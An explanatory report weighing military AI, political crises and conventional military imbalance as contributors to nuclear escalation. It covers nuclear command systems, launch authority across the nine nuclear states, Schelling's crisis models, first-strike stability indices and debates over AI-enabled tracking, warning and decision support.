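# How much AI, political crises and conventional military imbalance each contribute to nuclear escalation

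## The three factors, and what it means to weigh them

In nuclear escalation, a crisis or conventional conflict grows to the point where a state uses nuclear weapons. Threats and alerts are steps towards it. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

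People have long worried that leaders in a confrontation might end that record by choosing to use nuclear weapons, or that a state might do so because it is losing a conventional war. Military AI is a newer concern, and analysts disagree about how much it adds to the risk. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that AI brings new kinds of vulnerability and uncertainty into nuclear forces and could make unintended escalation more likely. Other writers put political choice first. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, holds that "truly inadvertent wars are rare" and that few wars have broken out without policymakers' authorisation.

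Both claims could be true. A president who launches because a computer wrongly reported an attack has still authorised the war. The rarity of unauthorised wars therefore shows that leaders nearly always make the decision, but it shows less about how good their information was.

### Kinds of escalation, and the three factors

Strategists sort escalation by what the escalating side intended. Their terms are older than the debate about AI. A RAND study of escalation, which Small Wars Journal summarised, used the same three terms for cases from the First World War to Somalia in the early 1990s.

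Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, as when a government whose army is collapsing fires a nuclear weapon at the invaders to stop them. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts intentionally but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. An air force might bomb a radar to clear the way for a conventional raid, unaware that the enemy also uses it to warn of nuclear attack, and the enemy might conclude that a nuclear strike is on its way. Accidental escalation results from error, malfunction or unauthorised action, as when a satellite falsely detects missiles and a leader retaliates.

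Political crisis is the broadest of the three factors. It is a confrontation in which leaders believe that vital interests are at stake, time is short and war has become more likely. This factor includes leaders' decisions, because a crisis consists largely of decisions to issue threats, raise alert levels, reject compromises or back down. Treating the crisis and the people who ran it as separate causes would count the same events twice.

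Conventional imbalance is a gap in non-nuclear military strength large enough that one side expects to lose a war fought without nuclear weapons, or is already losing one.

Military AI means machine-learning systems that armed forces use for sensing, analysis, advice, targeting or control of weapons. These systems derive their behaviour from data, whereas older military software follows rules that programmers wrote and is better called automation. Writers often blur this distinction. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile early-warning systems as "rule-based AI" that identifies a launch and its trajectory and sends the result to human operators for checking. By that definition, nuclear forces have used AI for decades, though they are only now adopting machine learning. The choice of definition affects any weighing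 of the three factors, because the historical record contains plenty of automation and almost no machine learning.

### From a sensor to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Other states publish much less about theirs, and the meaning of the term varies. Su and colleagues point out that in China the term refers mainly to the software of command systems.

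The American warning sequence begins with infrared satellites, which detect missile launches, and radars, which track incoming missiles. The warning system then compares sources that work on different physical principles, a practice called "dual phenomenology". A fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same moment.

If the warning looks real, or even just unusual, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and military leaders, who assess the attack and explain the options. According to the Congressional Research Service's account of presidential launch authority, the president can then pick a prepared plan from the "football", a case that a military aide carries, or ask for a new plan if there is time. He then proves his identity with codes from a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and to Strategic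 Command, which prepares the weapons for launch. Hardened satellites and relay aircraft help carry orders to the forces, including submarines at sea.

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After subtracting the time for detection, communication and launch, some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

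### Who decides, and how fast the weapons can go

The ten-minute figure applies only to a president who wants to launch before the attack lands. A launch-on-warning posture allows this, since a state can fire its missiles after it detects an attack and before the warheads arrive. American officials tend to call this "launch under attack", which Su and colleagues consider misleading because the US missiles would leave before any enemy warhead had exploded.

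A president can choose not to launch on warning. American submarines might survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early, so the United States can wait to retaliate. Defenders of launch on warning rely on the president having this choice, and add that being able to retaliate either promptly or later strengthens deterrence. Critics answer that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that prompt retaliation to any of them would have started a nuclear war.

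At the other end of the range, a state can store its warheads apart from its missiles, so that crews must mount the warheads before they can fire. The delay allows more time to discover that an alarm is false. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China and India used to keep warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, but may now occasionally mount a small number of warheads.

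States also differ in whether one leader can order a nuclear strike (sole authority) or a group must deliberate (collective authority). The American president has sole authority. He needs no agreement from Congress or the military, and neither can overrule him. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine nuclear-armed states, and the table shows its findings alongside SIPRI's warhead estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are with missiles or at bases with aircraft, and "stored" warheads are in reserve.

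| State | Who holds the authority (2019) | Collective deliberation | Deployed | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | No | 1,770 | 1,930 |
| Russia | President | No | 1,796 | 2,604 |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | No | 120 | 105 |
| France | President | No | 280 | 10 |
| China | Central Military Commission, under the president | Probably | 34 | 586 |
| India | Political council, under the prime minister | Probably | 12 | 178 |
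| Pakistan | Employment Control Committee | Probably | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | Prime minister | Probably not | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | Supreme leader | No | 0 | 60 |

The difference between one leader and a committee is smaller than the table suggests. The Nautilus Institute, a research group on security in Asia, finds that a single leader appears to hold authority in practically every nuclear-armed state, whatever the formal body. Lewis and Tertrais also note that a leader may have the legal right to order a launch but not the ability to carry it out alone. Many other people must act before a weapon is launched, and every nuclear state except North Korea claims to require two people at certain points in the chain. These rules guard mainly against unauthorised use and protect less against a valid order from a leader who has misread the situation.

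Finally, a state's nuclear doctrine affects how much conventional imbalance contributes to escalation. China and India have no-first-use policies, which are promises to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. The United States has never made this promise, and its president could lawfully order first use. A state that kept the promise would accept conventional defeat rather than deliberately use nuclear weapons first, but it is uncertain whether any government would keep it while losing.

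### Where AI can enter

According to a 2025 SIPRI analysis, AI can enter this machinery at three places: NC3, nuclear delivery vehicles, and conventional forces.

In NC3, machine learning can sift sensor data for signs of attack, help choose targets and feed decision-support systems, which are software that describes a situation, predicts events or recommends actions to a human who decides. The typical danger of these systems is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but a human who makes the final decision can still rely on the machine for every step before it.

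Delivery vehicles are the smallest category so far. The usual example is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself once at sea.

Conventional forces are perhaps the most important place where AI could affect nuclear escalation, and the least obvious. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, neither gains by striking first, even if it fears war. This condition is called crisis stability. Many sources call it strategic stability, but Su and colleagues use that term to cover a second condition too, that neither side has a reason to build more weapons. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces and their command systems, with nuclear or conventional weapons. If AI helps a state find hidden submarines or mobile missiles, the state can use its conventional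 forces for counterforce, and its opponent may fear losing its second-strike capability.

The other route is entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles, satellites or command links, so an attack on one can hit the other. For example, America's Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites carry communications for both. An enemy who disabled them to hamper a conventional campaign would also damage the links that carry nuclear orders.

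### Three senses of weight

A factor's weight is how much it changes the chance of nuclear use, but people who argue about it often have different quantities in mind.

One way to weigh a factor is by how often it is present when nuclear danger rises. Political crisis scores high almost by definition. Military AI scores near zero for the whole Cold War because it hardly existed then, so we can't use that low score to predict its role in the 2030s.

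Another is necessity, or whether the danger would have arisen without the factor. A factor's presence in a crisis doesn't show that it was necessary. For example, radars were on during many crises that they did nothing to cause.

The third is leverage, meaning how much a realistic change in the factor would change the probability. A government needs to know this when choosing between policies. A factor may be necessary for every nuclear danger and still have little leverage because it is almost impossible to alter. Nobody can abolish political crises, for example, but some governments could decide next year to keep a certain kind of software out of their warning centres.

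The senses diverged in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues say the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

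AI was part of that danger but probably not necessary to it, because the same missile with older guidance would have flown as fast towards the same base. Without the political crisis, no missile would have been fired. AI's influence might be growing, though, because Su and colleagues think those 30 to 45 seconds give Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its nuclear response with AI. The fighting hardly tested the effect of conventional imbalance, since it stopped before either army faced defeat.

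Leverage also depends on whether a factor is an independent cause, able to produce nuclear use by itself, or an amplifier, which only makes other causes more dangerous. A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let *c* be the chance of a serious crisis between nuclear-armed states in a given year, *u* the chance that such a crisis ends in nuclear use, and *a* the chance of nuclear use from a cause that needs no crisis. For small numbers the yearly risk is roughly

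*P* = *c* × *u* + *a*

With invented values of 10% for *c*, 1% for *u* and zero for *a*, the yearly risk is 0.10%. If AI acts as an amplifier and raises *u* to 1.5%, the risk becomes 0.15%. If AI is instead an independent cause, with *u* still at 1% and *a* at 0.05%, the risk is also 0.15%. But if diplomacy halves the number of crises, the risk falls to 0.075% in the amplifier case and only to 0.10% in the other.

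In the amplifier case, removing AI would eliminate a third of the risk and removing crises would eliminate all of it, so the two shares add up to 133%. When factors multiply each other, there is no correct way to split the risk between them into percentages that add up to 100, and any such split assumes that the factors work separately.

AI could resemble either of the two. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts who defend launch on warning think a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack, even in today's security environment. If they are right, a faulty AI warning does little in calm periods but could be disastrous when tensions are high. That would make AI mainly an amplifier. Crises also amplify themselves. HCSS, a strategic studies centre in The Hague, observes that once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in its own right,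 whatever started the crisis.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, so nobody can compare cases with AI to cases without it, and every estimate relies on indirect evidence. Formal models can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, given their assumptions, but their estimates of how much are only as good as the numbers that go in. Strategic argument can identify a mechanism but seldom shows how often it would operate. Records of past crises and false alarms provide evidence about presence and, where archives are good, about necessity. They cover political crises and automation well, but contain little about the conventional defeat of a nuclear-armed state and almost nothing about machine learning. Statistics can estimate how often crises occur, and forecasts quantify expert judgement, including about AI. Wargames and experiments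 come closest to measuring leverage because a researcher can change one factor and hold the others constant, although the players are not heads of government facing real losses. Simulations with language models measure how the models behave. Surveys of what militaries now field measure exposure, or how far AI has reached the places where it could do harm.

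## Formal models of crisis stability

A formal model of a crisis specifies a few players, the choices open to each, and a number for how much each player likes or dislikes each outcome. The analyst then works out what rational players would do.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, based the best-known model of nuclear crises on the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, perhaps out of the same fear, so either could shoot first to protect himself. Two nuclear-armed states are in a similar position if each could destroy many of the other's missiles by attacking first.

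### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a spiral of mutual fear could trap two rational players or only people who panic. In the version published in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), each player chooses to attack or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 1. If only one attacks, the attacker scores *h* and the other scores −*h*. If both attack, each scores zero. As long as *h* is below 1, both players do best when both hold back.

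Schelling then gave each player a fixed probability, known to both, of attacking when he should not. This probability could represent irrationality, a hidden preference for war, or an accident that launches the attacking force. Suppose *h* is 0.5. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking wrongly, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.40, so both hold back. At 80%, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so both attack. They switch to attacking when the probability exceeds 1 − *h*, which here is 50%.

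Schelling was looking for a spiral of mutual fear, but he found a threshold. Below it, the players' fears about each other's fears add no danger, because each can see that neither has enough reason to attack. War is certain if even one player is above it, because the other will attack to protect himself and the first player knows that.

Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn. A small chance of a mistaken attack on each turn adds up over a long game. At 5% per turn, for example, the total passes 50% after fourteen turns. A player who foresees this attacks at the start. If AI speeds up a crisis, as some fear, faster exchanges will mean more turns, but in Schelling's model extra turns add danger only if they raise the total chance of error.

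The result depends on the players calculating their best move and knowing the numbers that the other side is using. When Schelling instead modeled players who become more likely to attack as their fear grows, the spiral of mutual fear reappeared.

### When striking first pays

A simpler inequality, which is only an illustration and comes from none of the published models, shows where each of the three factors enters. A leader has to choose between striking first and waiting. Let *F* be the cost to his country of striking first, including whatever retaliation follows. Let *S* be the cost of being struck first, *L* the cost of losing the conventional war, and *p* the chance, as he sees it, that the opponent is about to strike. If he waits, he suffers *S* with probability *p* and *L* otherwise. Striking first therefore pays if

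*pS* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *F*

As long as *L* is below *F*, and *F* is below *S*, this is true when *p* is higher than a trigger value, *p*\*:

*p*\* = (*F* − *L*) / (*S* − *L*)

A low trigger is dangerous because a weaker suspicion is enough to justify an attack. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Situation | *F* | *S* | *L* | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
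| Better tracking of the enemy's forces | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Own forces better hidden | 80 | 85 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Losing the conventional war | 80 | 100 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Better tracking while losing | 40 | 100 | 60 | None |

Schelling expressed the same test as a comparison of two mistakes. At the starting point, a leader who attacks an opponent that was not going to strike loses 80 more than if he had waited. A leader who waits for an opponent that was going to strike loses 20 more than if he had attacked. So he should attack only if he thinks the odds of a strike are better than 80 to 20, a probability above 0.8.

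A political crisis mainly raises *p* by giving each side reasons to expect an attack. Conventional imbalance affects *L*. Military AI can affect *F*, *S* and *p*. If it helps a state find and destroy enemy missiles, *F* falls because fewer of them survive to retaliate. If it helps a state disperse its own missiles, *S* falls and the trigger rises, which makes the crisis safer. AI that made one army much stronger would also raise *L* for its opponent, but through the conventional imbalance.

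In the last row of the table, *L* is larger than *F*, so the leader does better by using nuclear weapons first, even if certain that the opponent will not strike. Better tracking alone leaves the trigger at 0.40 and the losing war alone leaves it at 0.50, but with both, the leader needs no trigger to strike first. It would therefore make little sense to attribute the resulting attack to only one of them.

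If one state can find the other's missiles more easily, the other has more to lose by waiting, so its *S* rises and its trigger falls. It also has more reason to expect an attack. These effects can occur whether or not AI can actually find well-hidden forces. SIPRI argues that AI is especially likely to raise the risk if it makes both the user and the adversary believe that an attack would be more effective.

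### Warnings, and what a leader already believes

AI can affect *p* through the warning system, but how much a warning changes *p* depends on how likely the leader already thought an attack was. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system detects 99% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of reporting an attack when there is none. In a quiet week, a leader might put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand. After an alarm, he should raise it to about 9%, far below a trigger of 80%. In a severe crisis, he might already put it at 20%, and the same alarm should raise it to about 96%.

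With the trigger at 0.80, an alarm from this system would justify an attack if the leader already put the chance of an enemy attack at about 4%. Lowering the trigger to 0.40 would reduce that figure to 0.7%. An AI system that tracks enemy missiles can therefore make a false alarm more dangerous, even if the alarm comes from an old radar with no AI.

Schelling built a second model around warning systems. A system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and for a given amount of money and ingenuity, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. Each player chooses how much evidence his system must give before he "retaliates". If he thinks an attack is more likely, he will usually require less evidence, which makes him more likely to attack by mistake. The other player sees this and may require less evidence too. Schelling found that these reactions can produce the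 spiral that rational players avoided in his first model. The spiral either settles down or keeps growing, depending on the model's parameters.

Even where the players' responses to each other settle into an equilibrium, both would be better off with less sensitive warning systems. In one symmetrical case, Schelling found that if both players had to have identical systems, their best agreement would be to have none. This assumes that each prefers peace to winning by surprise. An agreement would also be hard to enforce, because an inspector can count radars but cannot observe how much evidence an officer will require before raising an alarm. A machine-learning system would pose the same problem, since its operators could change the alarm threshold in software.

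Making warning systems more accurate is often safe, and Schelling thought a rich state might sensibly pay to improve its enemy's. But he noted that some improvements could leave both sides with more false alarms than before, depending on how they change the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. A government with a better detector can use it to reduce false alarms or to catch more attacks, and a frightened government may prefer the second.

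### Kent and Thaler's index

Schelling gave his players abstract scores. In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler tried to use actual arsenals to calculate how tempting a first strike would be. Kent explained the method in a memoir that RAND published in 2008. He was uneasy about the usual test of deterrence, which compared the outcome of attacking with the outcome of remaining at peace. He thought that in a crisis, Soviet or American leaders might instead compare striking first with striking second.

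The players are the United States and the Soviet Union, and each can strike first or wait. A side that strikes first spends some of its weapons on the other's forces, beginning with the easiest targets, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and going on to missiles in hardened silos. The weapons that remain on both sides then hit what Kent called "value", which includes population, industry and leadership. The cost to side A is

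*C* = *D*(A) + 0.3 × (1 − *D*(B))

where *D* is the fraction of a side's value that the war destroys. The second term counts damage that A failed to inflict on B. Kent gave it a weight of 0.3 because he assumed that each side would care more about limiting its own losses, though the method works with other weights. If each side loses 70% of its value, for instance, the cost to each is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.79.

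For each side, Kent and Thaler divided the cost of going first by the cost of going second, then multiplied the two ratios to get the index. An index of 1 means neither side gains anything by going first. An index of zero means at least one side could start a nuclear war at no cost to itself. Suppose a side would lose 30% of its value and destroy 80% of the enemy's if it struck first, but lose 80% and destroy 30% if it struck second. Its costs of going first and second are then 0.36 and 1.01. If both sides face these costs, the index is about 0.13.

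Each of the two ratios is *F*/*S*, the trigger from the inequality with *L* set to zero. The index therefore covers the part of the problem that AI might change by making forces easier or harder to find. If both ratios fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the index falls from 0.64 to 0.16. But it leaves out the conventional war and most of the political crisis. Kent deliberately excluded stress, bad information and misjudged intentions because he did not believe anyone could quantify them. A high index means that the weapons add little to the temptation to strike, but it does not measure how frightened the leaders are.

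*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found no undue instability in the superpowers' arsenals of the time. It also found that cutting the number of weapons alone would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the type and basing of the forces mattered more. Missile defences complicate this, since a defence that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concluded that both countries could have enough defence to stop an accidental launch without undermining stability, but that the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level.

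*Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) models two sides with 1,000 missiles each and three warheads on every missile. It calculates the ratio of the cost of striking first to the cost of striking second, so a lower ratio means a stronger incentive to strike first. The ratio is about 0.25 when a warhead is almost certain to destroy its target missile, and rises to 1 as the kill probability falls to 0.4. The model does not include AI, but if AI guided warheads to mobile launchers that used to escape, it would push a real arsenal towards the lower, more dangerous end of this range.

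However, Canavan thought that real kill probabilities in the 1990s were around 0.6 to 0.8, and found that the ratio changed little in that range. He also found that putting fewer warheads on each missile made both sides safer. With one warhead per missile, an attacker has to use about as many missiles as it destroys, and the ratio stays near 1. A government worried about better tracking could therefore compensate by putting fewer warheads on each of its missiles, even if it could not control its opponent's software.

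### Backing down, and losing

A first-strike advantage is not enough to make a crisis unstable, so all these calculations may overstate its danger. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) studies games in which each side has an advantage in striking first, and identifies four general conditions that guarantee neither ever does.

The inequality can show how that is possible. It gives the leader only two choices, to strike or to wait, but real leaders can usually make a concession. Suppose that conceding brings a loss of 30 and reliably ends the crisis. Even if an enemy attack is otherwise certain, conceding is better than striking first, which brings a loss of 80. Striking first becomes attractive again if the enemy would not believe the concession, or if the loss from conceding rises above 80 because the enemy wants the country itself. Schelling made a related point about deterrence,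 that an enemy needs "some tolerable recourse" if he is not to react like a trapped lion. Models that leave out the option to concede will overstate how much improved missiles or algorithms add to the danger.

SIPRI, citing Larsen's game-theoretical article *Deliberate nuclear first use in an era of asymmetry* (2024), says that a nuclear-armed state that sees its conventional forces as inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Unlike Schelling's path to nuclear use, this one does not require fear of a surprise attack. The weaker side might use a nuclear weapon to stop an offensive or to frighten the enemy into ending the war.

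In the inequality, this happens when *L* exceeds *F*. Losing a conventional war is normally better than losing a nuclear one, but *L* can exceed *F* if a leader thinks the enemy might stop after he uses one or two weapons. Suppose he assigns a loss of 100 to full retaliation, 10 to the enemy backing down, and 60 to defeat. Using the weapons would then reduce his expected loss unless the chance of full retaliation was above about 56%. The result depends on that chance and on how bad defeat is, and defeat may be much worse for the leader than for his country.

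### The stability-instability paradox

The models so far treat the war or crisis as given. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, argued in the 1960s that nuclear stability could lead states to fight more often, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, they may feel freer to start a conventional war.

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) formally models a side's incentive to strike first, which depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do. In the model, the probability of conventional war falls dramatically when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because both sides avoid fighting that could lead to a nuclear strike.

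This makes it harder to say whether a destabilising technology raises the total risk. In the earlier example, AI raised the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use from 1% to 1.5%, which raised the yearly risk from 0.10% to 0.15%. But if the added danger made governments cautious enough to cut the yearly chance of a serious crisis from 10% to 6%, the yearly risk would fall to 0.09%.

The risk of escalation can make governments avoid crises only if they know about it. An enemy missile that leaders can see can deter them, but an undiscovered fault in a warning system makes each crisis more dangerous without making anyone avoid one. AI that makes forces visibly vulnerable and AI that fails in unexpected ways could therefore have opposite effects on how often states fight.

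### Handing a threat to a machine

An enemy may doubt a threat to retaliate, because once the attack has happened, carrying out the threat may bring the retaliator nothing except more destruction. Schelling described several ways to make such a threat believable. A state can put a trip wire across the enemy's path, stake its honour on responding, or give the weapons and the responsibility to whoever has the strongest resolve.

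Automating retaliation can make the threat of it more credible, because a machine would not reconsider. Suppose that an aggressor would gain 60 from an attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. If the aggressor thinks a human leader would retaliate half the time, the expected loss is 50 and the attack looks worthwhile. If a machine would retaliate 95% of the time, the expected loss is 95 and the aggressor is deterred, provided that the aggressor knows about the machine and believes it will work.

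A machine programmed to retaliate can deter attacks because it won't hesitate, but for the same reason it may launch on a false report of an attack when a human might wait. In a hypothetical case where humans are in charge, an enemy attacks in 4% of crises and half of those attacks lead to nuclear retaliation, so 2% of crises end in nuclear war. A machine that deterred all of these attacks would still increase the number of nuclear wars if it launched by mistake in more than 2% of crises. An override would reduce the mistakes, but an enemy who knows that a leader can switch the machine off may doubt the threat again.

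Two such machines would be worse than one. If both governments commit themselves to respond automatically, neither can back down when the other fails to, and a mistaken launch by one machine would be a real attack that triggers the other. Even before any launch, each government would have to include the chance of a mistaken launch by the other in *p*.

A threat can also be credible without being automatic. Schelling argued that a state can make a "threat that leaves something to chance" by entering a situation that might get out of hand, which the enemy must then take into account. This works because governments do not fully control events in a crisis. AI could make such threats more frightening by adding sources of error, but a state that exploits this cannot choose when an error happens. Researchers have used a survey experiment to test whether people find automated threats more believable.

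### How far to trust the numbers

Schelling wrote that assuming rationality makes the theory much easier to build, but that one should judge afterwards whether the result is a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) approached the problem by modelling how people make decisions. A desperate leader might attack well below his trigger, or might not compare the costs at all.

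Even when a model assumes rational leaders, its results depend heavily on values that the modeller has to assume. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, solved two versions of an escalation model of conventional and nuclear war. Whether a side pre-empted depended on the structure of the game and the values they assigned to the outcomes. Canavan acknowledges that combining the costs of striking first and striking second into an index involves an arbitrary choice. Using their ratio or their difference generally gives similar results, but he found that an index based only on the cost of striking second, which some Russian analysts used, disagreed strongly with both.

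The illustrative inequality has the same weakness. If *S* is 100 but *F* could be from 70 to 90 and *L* from zero to 40, the trigger could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. That range is as wide as the change from 0.8 to 0.4 that better tracking produced in the table. Nobody has measured *F* for a real state or how much an AI system would reduce it.

Kent used his index only to compare one set of forces with another, not to measure stability in absolute terms. The same restraint makes sense when applying formal models to AI. The models give good reason to think that a system that exposes hidden missiles is more dangerous in a crisis than in calm, and more dangerous still to a state that is losing a war. But they cannot be used to estimate whether the system would double the risk of nuclear use or raise it by 1 percent.

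## Arguments about what military AI changes

A formal model can assume that AI exposes hidden missiles or leaves a leader less time to decide, but whether it would do so is still debated because there is very little evidence. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that militaries began bringing AI into their nuclear forces too recently for anyone to measure the effect, and that people can make a logical case on either side.

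The disagreements are about four things AI might change: how easily an attacker can find nuclear forces, how fast leaders have to act, what advice they receive, and how likely a conventional attack is to also damage nuclear systems.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, or by hiding them, usually on submarines or trucks. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining both methods, because more accurate weapons can destroy hardened targets and better sensors can find hidden ones. Neither trend requires AI, but AI could help interpret what the sensors collect. Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that data analytics and computer vision, combined with drones and precise weapons, are making the hunt for mobile missiles "faster, cheaper, and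 better".

The benefit of faster analysis depends on how long the whole attack takes. Suppose a drone photographs a missile launcher that can drive at 60 km/h. Ten minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square km. After 30 minutes, it could be anywhere within 30 km, an area of about 2,800 square km. If one warhead could disable any launcher within 3 km, the attacker would need at least 12 warheads to cover the smaller area and at least 100 to cover the larger one. Launchers that have to stay on roads would be easier to find than this suggests.

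AI can shorten the time it takes to recognise a launcher and send its position to a weapon, but not the weapon's flight time. If analysis and communication take 20 minutes and the flight takes 10, instant analysis and communication would reduce the area where the launcher could be from 2,800 to 314 square km, but no further. If the flight takes 30 minutes, the area would be at least 2,800 square km even with no delay before launch. An attacker could avoid this limit by sending new positions to the weapon in flight, but would then have to track every launcher continuously across a hostile country. Horowitz thinks this would require a lot of confidence in uncertain technology, especially as the defender would be trying to hide its launchers.

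Better tracking threatens small arsenals most. Suppose it raises an attacker's probability of destroying each launcher from 0.80 to 0.95, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of destroying all the launchers in an arsenal of 20 then rises from about 1% to 36% (0.95^20), but for an arsenal of 100 it reaches only 0.6%. SIPRI likewise expects large and diverse arsenals to remain relatively secure, while smaller forces such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable.

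However, the launchers' chances of survival might not be independent. If a single algorithm finds either every launcher or none, and works 95% of the time, the chance that none survives is 95% however many there are. But the attacker would face a 5% chance of retaliation from the entire force, which may be more than enough to deter it.

Submarines are hard to find, but an attacker could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and use machine learning to pick out the sound of a submarine. Horowitz doubts that this would make submarines easy to find throughout the oceans. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and must stay quiet, and communicating under water is physically difficult. Watching even a few known passages would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve, as well as AI.

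The defender can also respond. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of studies on whether machine learning, small satellites and other technologies will let major powers destroy each other's retaliatory forces. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's society even after suffering a first strike. Glaser reports that, overall, the studies suggest America's prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation are "poor and declining". According to *Variable MADness*, an online essay, part of his reasoning is that a modest investment in retaliatory forces can offset a very large investment in attacking them.

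Deception is one cheap response to better detection of mobile missiles, and a theme of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Twenty launchers among 80 convincing decoys would force an attacker to treat all 100 as targets. AI might help the attacker spot decoys, but it might also help the defender make better ones. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as coevolving, so forecasts of better detection should also account for changes in concealment.

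Lieber and Press could be right about some pairs of states and Glaser about others. Glaser's studies concern major powers, which can afford more submarines, launchers and decoys. Pakistan or North Korea might not be able to keep up with a much richer opponent.

### Less time to decide, or more

Militaries want AI partly to act faster than their opponents. Horowitz describes how this could affect nuclear weapons even if no government puts AI in its nuclear forces. A state that fears losing a conventional war within hours might worry that its leaders will have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear use. It could then adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, which means authorising lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition instead of deliberation.

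Horowitz, however, points out that states already plan for conventional defeat, including at short notice, so losing quickly would not necessarily undermine deterrence. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) argues that AI might also give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, because it could recognise patterns in warning data faster than people can. If a president had eight minutes to respond to an attack and software detected it two minutes earlier, he would have ten.

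Both effects could happen at once, since the enemy's conventional AI might shorten a war while a state's own warning AI gives it more time to assess an alarm. But earlier detection only helps if people can use the extra minutes to check whether the alarm is real. Messmer notes that it is difficult to understand how a neural network reached its answer, so officers may be unable to check its reasoning in time. They would need to compare its warning with separate evidence, as the United States does by comparing satellite and radar data. But if the same machine-learning system interpreted both, one flaw could produce matching errors.

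Suitable training data is also scarce. There have been too few real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. Messmer adds that data from peacetime or other kinds of crisis may not prepare a system for a nuclear crisis. The system may therefore be least reliable during a nuclear crisis, when leaders most need the extra time.

### Better or worse advice

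SIPRI argues that even a decision-support system that only describes events can influence leaders' decisions through its layout and wording. Fluent answers may also lead people to overestimate what a system can do. SIPRI distinguishes between puzzles, such as calculating where a missile will land, and mysteries, such as what an enemy leader intends. AI is better at puzzles, but decisions about escalation often depend on mysteries.

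People are not very good at these mysteries either. Horowitz says that tired, angry or poorly trained officers make mistakes, and an algorithm might make fewer. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, argues that AI could help leaders explore far more ways a crisis might develop than their staff could alone. He thinks refusing to use it would also be risky, because leaders would rely on narrower evidence.

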